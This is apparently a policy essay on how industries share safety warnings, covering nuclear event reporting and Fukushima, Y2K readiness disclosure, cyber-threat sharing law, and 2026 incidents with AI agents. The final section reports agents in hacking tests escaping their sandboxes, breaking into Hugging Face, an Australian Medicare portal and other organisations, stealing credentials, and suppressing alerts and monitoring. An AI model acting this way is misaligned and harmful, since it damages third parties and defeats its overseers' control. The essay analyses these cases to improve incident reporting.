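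In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale, so that governments and the public could compare events. It runs from level 1, a minor anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island rates a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. The IAEA asks countries to report events of level 2 or higher within 24 hours, but the country where the event happens chooses the rating and nobody can overrule it.

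Governments also review one another's nuclear regulation under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Every three years each member submits a report, and the other members question it. According to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026), thirteen members submitted no report for the 2026 meeting and eleven submitted theirs late. None of the thirteen runs a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports mattered little. But China, which has more than fifty reactors, was among those that reported late.

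### What Fukushima revealed

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres.

TEPCO had known that larger waves were possible. In 2002 a government panel warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied this warning to the plant and calculated a wave of 15.7 metres. The managers doubted the assumption behind the figure, so they asked a civil engineering society to study the question and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

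Japan's nuclear regulator had known since 2006 that a flood could cut off all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but ordered no changes. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary commission later concluded that the industry had captured it.

TEPCO had completed the first of the four steps of shared anticipation, looking for the danger. It then told the regulator very late, disputed what the calculation meant and put off paying for protection. Its request for further study resembles the slow assessments that let governments delay reporting an outbreak. Such delays look defensible at the time. In TEPCO's case, more evidence might have shown that the wall was high enough.

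WANO's reviewers missed the tsunami danger at Fukushima Daiichi because they mainly examined how staff operated a plant and took its design and sea defences as given. An international team that reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007 judged it effectively independent. Yet the Japanese industry already knew how to build a plant that could survive the tsunami. Another company had built the Onagawa plant on higher ground, and it shut down safely even though it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi.

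The event scale did little to clarify the severity of the disaster during the accident. Japan first rated the accident a 4, then raised the rating to 5 a week after the tsunami and to 7 only after a month. France's regulator had publicly rated it a 6 within four days.

Fukushima also confirmed that an accident at one operator's plant could harm all the others. Nearly all of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years, and Germany decided to close its own. In 2012 Japan created a more independent regulator, which can make old plants meet new standards. WANO extended its reviews to design and emergency planning and made them more frequent. US operators set up shared depots in Memphis and Phoenix with pumps and generators that can reach any plant in the country within 24 hours. The IAEA, which had mostly passed on Japan's information during the accident, gained a mandate to publish its own analysis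 of future accidents. Governments were less willing to accept binding rules. Switzerland proposed a treaty amendment on upgrading existing reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

### Would the design work for AI companies?

INPO had few companies to persuade. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counts 26 owners of 66 US nuclear sites. Even fewer companies now build frontier AI, although they are spread over several countries and others may catch up. INPO itself is struggling to recruit newcomers. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and its chair defends this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed under a stricter regulator, and the newcomers have not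 yet shown that they share it.

AI companies are less certain to share a reputation than nuclear operators were. If a company would gain more from customers leaving a rival after an accident than it would lose through lower public trust and new regulation, it has no financial reason to help prevent the accident. A US power company in 1979 could not gain this way, because households had to buy from their local utility. Trout expects a major AI accident to damage the whole industry, though he had no such accident to judge by when he wrote in December 2025.

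Local monopolies also made it easier for power companies to share what they knew. A company that taught another how to maintain a pump lost no customers. AI companies lack this protection because they compete directly for customers. The nuclear record does suggest that sharing can survive some competition. Many US states opened their electricity markets from the late 1990s, and NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* describes plants that spent fewer days out of service afterward. Their owners stayed in INPO. But electricity is the same whoever produces it, whereas an AI company that explains how it controls a model may also reveal how it made the model better than its rivals'.

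Incident reports may be easier to share than methods. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a dedicated body through which AI companies would exchange reports of security incidents, anonymised where necessary. INPO does something similar when it removes a plant's name. Anonymity would be harder to preserve among a handful of AI companies, because their engineers could often guess which company had the problem.

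AI companies also lack a regulator like the NRC. Frontier models don't need a federal operating licence in the United States, so no agency can threaten to withdraw one. The companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is a very long way from becoming another INPO. He would require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect them and charge careless ones more. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would stand to gain from such a rule. The proposal would put financial pressure on developers, as INPO can on nuclear operators, but Peach Bottom's owners faced that pressure too, and the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to.

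Inspectors also have to know what a safe operation looks like. INPO could borrow engineers who had run similar reactors for years, but experienced reviewers still overlooked the sea wall at Fukushima. No AI company has more than a few years' experience with its current systems. At first, a grade for an AI developer would probably measure whether it followed its own procedures more than how likely it was to cause a disaster.

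## The year 2000 computer problem and cyber-security sharing

US nuclear companies set up a joint safety body only after an accident had hurt them all. In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world prepared for a computer fault before it had done much damage. They had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly when most of the problems were expected to start.

### A fault with a known date

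To save expensive storage, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so a computer could read 2000 as 1900. Some errors appeared years before 2000. In 1988 a supermarket rejected tinned meat that seemed to be more than 80 years past its date, according to Gulf Times, and in 1992 a kindergarten in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to enrol.

Repairs were tedious because lengthening the date in one program could require changes in every program and database connected to it. As The New York Review of Books pointed out, a company whose systems worked had good reason to leave them alone until the century was nearly over.

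The US government expected the country to spend $114 billion on the year 2000 problem between 1995 and 2001, including $32 billion in 1998 and $29 billion in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reports that John Koskinen, who led the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, put the world total at $200 billion, half of it American. *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), cites a figure as high as $500 billion. These estimates are rough, partly because many companies replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

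### Persuading companies to talk

A bank that had repaired its own systems could still be in trouble if its telephone company had not, so companies needed to know how ready the others were. But their lawyers often advised them to say nothing about their own readiness. If a manufacturer told customers that its pumps would keep working and the pumps then stopped, the customers could quote the statement in court.

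The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, already required listed companies to tell investors about serious risks. A US Senate committee called this requirement a blunt tool. It found the filings of March 1998 disappointing, and some companies had left out the year 2000 problem because they did not consider it a material threat. That August the SEC told companies to describe their state of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans.

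In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The law generally barred plaintiffs from using a company's readiness statement to prove that its product was faulty. A company that gave out wrong information in good faith was largely safe from lawsuits over it, but one that knowingly lied was not. Competitors could work together on repairs without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices or divide up markets. The antitrust exemption ended in July 2001, when companies would no longer need it. The law did not shield what companies told investors in their SEC filings.

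The government left repairs to each system's owner. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report, explains that government help could have encouraged owners to neglect the problem. It credits public scrutiny with raising private spending.

Officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998. Two months later they had a small joint office in Washington, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, run under UN auspices with World Bank money. The center could not order repairs, but it put national coordinators in touch with each other, passed on advice, and collected their reports as midnight reached each time zone.

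Barrett, whose work on thresholds is discussed above, has explained why such a weak institution could be enough. Uncertainty about a threshold can lead countries to do too little, but in this case everyone knew the date. Each party also had its own reason to act. If a repair costs a company 1 and prevents a loss of 4 from the failure of its own systems, the company gains 3 whatever other companies do.

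Some of the benefits of repair did depend on other companies. If the company would lose the same 4 whenever its electricity supplier failed, the repair would be worth making only if the chance of the power staying on was more than one in four. This is an assurance problem, and a credible statement from the supplier could solve it. The 1998 law made such statements less risky.

### Success or waste

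Few serious failures occurred at the start of 2000, even in countries that had done little to prepare. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Quiggin writes that Eastern Europe and poorer countries ignored the problem almost entirely. Precautions against failures abroad proved unnecessary. A British task force had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year, and the United States and Australia had begun withdrawing embassy staff from some countries.

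Quiggin concluded that most of the money had been wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the rest only if they failed. Small businesses in the United States had largely done this, without much trouble.

The President's Council replied that the countries that spent little had fewer computers, or had borrowed what the United States had learned. Quiggin calls the first answer absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. Countries with older equipment should also have had more faults, since the problem was worst in old programs. He thinks the second answer is hard to reconcile with the official account that someone had to check vast numbers of individual devices. Australia could also have borrowed the American lessons if doing so worked so well.

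Australia perhaps could have, but not every country could. A correction to widely used software is a best-shot good, so once an American company had paid for it, an Italian bank could get it in an update. The fact that Italy had little trouble at New Year therefore doesn't prove that the original repairs were unnecessary. It is much better evidence that checking lifts, fax machines and vending machines one by one was unnecessary, because nobody in America could do that for Italy.

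Tests before 2000 had found real faults. *Y2K*, an online essay that treats the effort as a success, reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks forward in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor because they could not recognise the date. The Swedish test supports both sides, since the fault was real but the system failed safely, as Quiggin says well-designed machinery does.

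Some faults also got through. The United States lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome, and the hospital took months to notice. Waiting for systems to fail before fixing them is sensible only when the failures are obvious and quick to repair.

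Quiggin thinks the evidence against large-scale repairs was decisive by the middle of 1999, since many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. But by then Americans had spent $32 billion in 1998 and perhaps half of the $29 billion they would spend in 1999. Even if he is right, stopping then would have saved less than half of the total.

### Why prevention earns little credit

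After a country has prepared, a quiet outcome is weak evidence of whether the preparation was worthwhile. Suppose an observer thinks the fault was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a harmless fault was certain to cause no visible trouble. In a country that had repaired its systems, a dangerous fault also had a 95% chance of causing none, so after a quiet New Year the observer should still think it 49% likely that the fault was dangerous. In an unprepared country, where that chance was only 20%, a quiet New Year should lower the estimate to 17%. If imported repairs had raised the chance to 60%, the estimate should fall only to 38%. Much of the argument about Italy is over whether 17% or 38% is closer to the truth.

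Managers spent heavily on preventing year 2000 failures even though prevention earns little credit, which Quiggin attributes to fear of blame. A manager who argued for waiting would get little thanks for the money saved but could be fired or sued if anything broke, while one who repaired everything could claim success if nothing did. The fear of lawsuits was strongest in English-speaking countries, which Quiggin thinks partly explains why they spent the most. By contrast, a government that detects an outbreak has a reason to stay quiet, because it may be punished for reporting it.

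Governments preparing for floods and storms rarely face such a clear test, because nobody knows when disaster will strike and most leaders will have left office before it does. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether American voters reward leaders for preparing anyway. They combined results from roughly 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood defences. Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual politics would not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

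When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

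Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about $49.4 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one term, but they wear out, and money invested elsewhere would earn interest. After allowing for both, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

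The $15 figure is imprecise. The margin of error for savings in the first term runs from about $1.60 to $13 for each dollar spent. The $15 is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project might be less urgent. But even at the low end of the range, a dollar spent on preparedness saved more than a dollar within one term.

Relief paid earlier in a term won about as many votes as relief paid in its last year, so short memories do not seem to explain the voters' behaviour. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, not when it paid for clearing debris or rebuilding public property. That may be why they ignored preparedness, which consists almost entirely of public goods. But only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to test this explanation properly.

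The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public interest in preparedness than legislators usually assume. Both findings could be true, because people may support flood defences when asked but still vote on other matters. Preparedness may win more votes when it is visible. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants to plan for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats, who ran it, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

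### Sharing warnings of cyber-attacks

Unlike the year 2000 problem, cyber-attacks have no end date, and attackers change their methods when defenders learn them. In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive on protecting essential services that encouraged each industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center. Banks founded one of the first in 1999. More than twenty others now serve industries such as electricity, aviation, health care and car making. In 2025 the White House proposed one for AI.

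Most members are companies in the centre's industry, and larger ones commonly pay higher fees. They share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from and the deceptive emails it used, along with newly found weaknesses and ways to block them. The centre's analysts can remove the victim's name before circulating the warning. Colour labels show how far recipients may pass it on.

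A company that reports an attack takes several risks. Customers may sue, or a regulator may investigate. If the news leaks, the company's reputation suffers. Rivals may use the report to strengthen their own systems, or use the company's trouble to win customers. In return, the company gets only the warnings that others choose to send.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analysed this trade-off mathematically in 2003. In their model, sharing let companies get the same level of security for less money, but each was tempted to use the others' information and withhold its own. Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. They found that companies that shared more also invested more in security, and that sharing was most valuable in highly competitive industries. Both papers derive companies' behaviour from stated assumptions, so they don't show how much real members share.

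The government also runs an automated exchange, separate from the industry centres. In 2020, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that few participants contributed information to it, and that much of what they shared lacked the context needed to act on it. A second report, in 2024, found that the number of warnings had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing.

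Industry centres can exclude a member that never contributes, which gives them an advantage over the exchanges of information between governments described earlier. Their warnings are therefore not a pure public good. But excluding a member also leaves its systems less protected, and attackers can use those systems to reach other members. When reporting is anonymous, members also cannot see who is free riding, though the centre's staff often can.

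### Federal agencies and the 2015 law

Clinton's directive also gave each industry a lead federal agency, now called a sector risk management agency. This agency works with companies to assess risks, passes on government warnings and helps during an attack. The Treasury does this for banks, the Department of Energy for power companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water utilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is responsible for eight of the sixteen sectors and coordinates the rest.

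Naming a department the lead agency does not by itself give it the power to set rules. In 2023 the EPA told states to check the cyber-security of water systems during their regular inspections. Several states and two trade associations sued, and the EPA withdrew the instruction within months. In 2026 attackers hit water and wastewater systems in several states.

Congress tried to make sharing safer with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law lets companies share signs of attacks and defensive measures with the government and with one another. According to the American Public Power Association (2025), it also gives them limited liability and antitrust protection. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The law firm Hunton's summary, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, lists further safeguards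 covering public disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. These provisions reduce the legal risks of sharing, but customers may still leave a company once they learn of an attack.

Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire on 30 September 2025, revived it in November, let it lapse again for a few days, and renewed it in February 2026. During the first gap, officials and industry executives worried that the government was receiving less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that these short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. A company under attack may have only hours to decide whether to tell others, and it will probably hesitate if its lawyers must first check whether the legal protection still applies.

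A stopgap budget has since extended the law to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. Paul chairs the committee responsible and wants changes to protect free speech. Industry groups say another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse that companies and agencies use to find and fix software weaknesses.

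MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but that in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, for reasons unrelated to cyber-security. In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap budget that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Unless Congress renews the law in that budget or another bill, its protections will lapse for the third time in fifteen months.

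## AI incidents of 2026: who found out, and who was told

A company can warn others about a cyber-attack only if it notices the attack. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a long task by itself and can use tools such as a web browser. In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of several organisations. The organisations did not notice, and the companies running the agents often took weeks or months to find out.

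Most of these agents were taking hacking tests, which developers use before releasing a model to measure how dangerous it could be. They should have stayed inside sealed test environments, but they reached the internet and broke into real systems. The table lists the main cases by date. A dash means the date is not known.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
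|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: an Anthropic model goes astray in a hacking test | August | — | — | September |
| From April: three Anthropic models enter three organisations | 24 July | 27 July, to the two it could reach | None mentioned | 30 July |
| May: a Google model enters three companies | — | — | — | September |
| 19 June, Australian time: an OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal | By 12 August | 10 September | The same email; the Prime Minister's office learned nine days later | 24 September |
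| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Date unknown: a Meta model enters another company | — | — | — | August |
| Various dates: OpenAI agents misuse other websites and services | In a review begun after July | More than 100 organisations by 26 September | US agencies were among the organisations affected | 25 September |

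### How one disclosure led to another

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In an August technical report, OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and copied four private collections of code. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test they were taking. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

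Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, KQED reports. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and the next day it asked whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face login credentials among files their agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

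An OpenAI announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. In the most serious one, a model got into a company's database and extracted credentials. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

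OpenAI also searched its records and found the Australian case. So one public disclosure led two companies to find incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Meta's case instead became public when the news site The Information reported it, and Meta then confirmed it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs with the help of an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found while preparing material requested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

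### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

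On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs, and on 6 July told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. People in one part of the company had seen the danger, but the company had not agreed on what it meant, much as the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse failed to reach Three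 Mile Island.

OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog within about a day of the alert. Software companies have long expected this of one another, and they know whom to tell. No such custom exists for warning others about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI told ITPro that AI developers still lack a clear standard for reporting it.

Most of what is known about the early signs comes from OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack independently. Their report covers only 26 June to 13 July, so it omits the warning in May. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents, and that these investigations could take weeks or months.

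### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows that a long time can pass before anyone is told, even when the victim is a government. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get the data it was looking for from a public health institute's site, it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records.

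Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber-security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

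The breach happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The government received the email 83 days later, or 84 counting from the American date. OpenAI had documented the breach within 54 days, but did not tell anyone in Australia for at least another 29 days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion and promised to find out why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks, though it is not clear whether Altman knew.

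Anthropic notified victims much faster once it knew, but it also took a long time to find out. Its earliest case in the July review dates from April, so at least 85 days passed before Anthropic discovered it, and another three before it notified the victims. In both cases, checking for incidents earlier could have saved more time than notifying victims faster.

### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

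An early warning could have helped most at Irregular, a firm that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during Irregular's tests, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Meta also blamed its incident on a mistake in Irregular's settings. Google's case reportedly involved Irregular too, but little is public about it. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, dates Google's case to May and calls it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's incidents happened earlier, in January and April.

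Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that Irregular was also linked to OpenAI. That link cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. The agents in that attack broke out of the environment instead of finding an open connection.

Nobody noticed Anthropic's April incident at the time, so nobody could warn Irregular. If Anthropic had warned it at once, Irregular could have checked every client's tests, perhaps in time to prevent Google's incident in May. A supplier shared by several rivals can spread one mistake to all of them, but it can also pass on a correction without the rivals having to talk to one another.

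OpenAI could have told other developers on 27 June that agents were misusing their test environments. If it had, Anthropic might have begun its search 26 days earlier. Anthropic needed only a day to find its three cases, so an earlier search would probably have found any that had already happened. Anthropic has not published the date of each case, so it is impossible to say whether the warning would have prevented any of them.

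A warning to Hugging Face might also have helped. In May, OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally left on the public internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but the agents used exposed credentials again in July. If OpenAI had noticed at the time and told Hugging Face, the platform could have looked for exposed credentials and cancelled them. But agents can find more than one way in, so this might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI could have done more to prevent it by keeping the tests off after 5 July.

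The list of incidents is incomplete. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that similar incidents had happened earlier without becoming public, according to 24 часа's *OpenAI уведомява*. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records and expected the review to take months.

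The number of known incidents is also a poor measure of which company is most careless. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't search. Developers missing from the table may have had no incidents, or they may not have looked for any.

### The channels for reporting

Several arrangements for sharing information about AI dangers already existed or were planned. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, announced a sharing agreement among its members in 2025. California and New York have passed laws that require reports of the most serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how they can comply. The White House proposed an information-sharing centre for AI in July 2025.

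| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A member chooses to share a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability | None | Other members | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after a loss of control or tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
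| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber-security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
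| Proposed US sharing centre | None set | None set | Operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies | None set |

The Forum's agreement could have covered every incident in the first table, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all members. But it doesn't require them to share anything. Members' exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI shared its concerns in May or June. In its account, Anthropic credits OpenAI's public announcement with prompting its search, which suggests that no private warning had done so. Neither Irregular nor Hugging Face was a member, so a warning inside the Forum would have reached them only if someone passed it on.

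SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the first threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the 2026 incidents came close to either threshold, and none is known to have injured anyone.

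The remaining trigger is deception. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls in July, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company. The law also exempts tests designed to bring out deception, though this test was designed to measure hacking. In most of Anthropic's runs, the models believed that their targets were part of the exercise, so they were not trying to deceive anyone. The Medicare case probably doesn't meet the trigger either. A later discovery fits better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI would still have to judge that this behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

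New York's law came too late to apply to any of these cases. The version that legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have fit them better, because it covered incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company seems to qualify. The state amended the law to resemble California's before it took effect.

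The EU code comes closest to covering what happened at Hugging Face, because it names serious cyber-security breaches as a category. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers. If the code applied, OpenAI's first report was due five days after it recognised the incident on 20 July, and by then it had already disclosed the incident publicly. The other model was a prototype for internal research. Because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, OpenAI could argue that they did not cover the prototype, or the internal agent in the Medicare case. The EU also could not fine the developers of such models until 2 August.

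Even a strict deadline would have had limited effect in Australia. If OpenAI had followed the EU's five-day limit, counting from 12 August, it would have reported the breach by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. New York's 72-hour limit would have meant a report by 15 August, and California's 15-day limit a report by 27 August. But those reports would have gone to officials in Brussels, Albany or Sacramento, and none of these rules requires a developer to tell the victim. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident, which in these cases took weeks or months.

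The proposed US centre might have helped on 16 July, when Hugging Face knew how it had been attacked but not by whom. The centre could have circulated the signs of the attack, and OpenAI might have recognised its own server's name sooner. It would have done little for an Australian agency that did not know anything was wrong.

### What companies risk by reporting

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" for a company that tested dangerous models without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state brought two claims, under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on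 which OpenAI lost control of agents, which OpenAI itself had disclosed to the state.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 occasions as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe up to $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The state is also seeking court orders and wants OpenAI to give up profits, which could cost the company far more. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

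The suit targets OpenAI's testing and its allegedly misleading promises about safety, and a state can hardly ignore such conduct just because the company admits to it. Still, another developer deciding how thoroughly to search its own records may see the suit as a penalty for reporting, like the penalties that discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after 16 July, because Hugging Face was already investigating. Anthropic had more of a choice, since its victims had noticed nothing. It came forward anyway, perhaps because it expected the story to get out or because its staff thought they owed it to the victims.

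Australia is trying to reduce this penalty while making reports compulsory. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI had broken no existing Australian law. The government plans to create a new regulator and set a deadline for reporting incidents, but has not said how long companies will have. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Ministers are also considering making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

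OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents, and acknowledged that disclosure is now voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. They have a commercial reason to want this duty, because a company that reports voluntarily draws lawsuits and bad publicity that a rival avoids by staying silent, and the law would require both to report.

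But if companies must report the incidents they know about, they could be safer not looking for them, even if prompt reports are protected. The Australian plan partly addresses this. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could penalise developers that refuse independent checks of their models. These checks would have to include records of past tests, because Anthropic found its incidents in those records.

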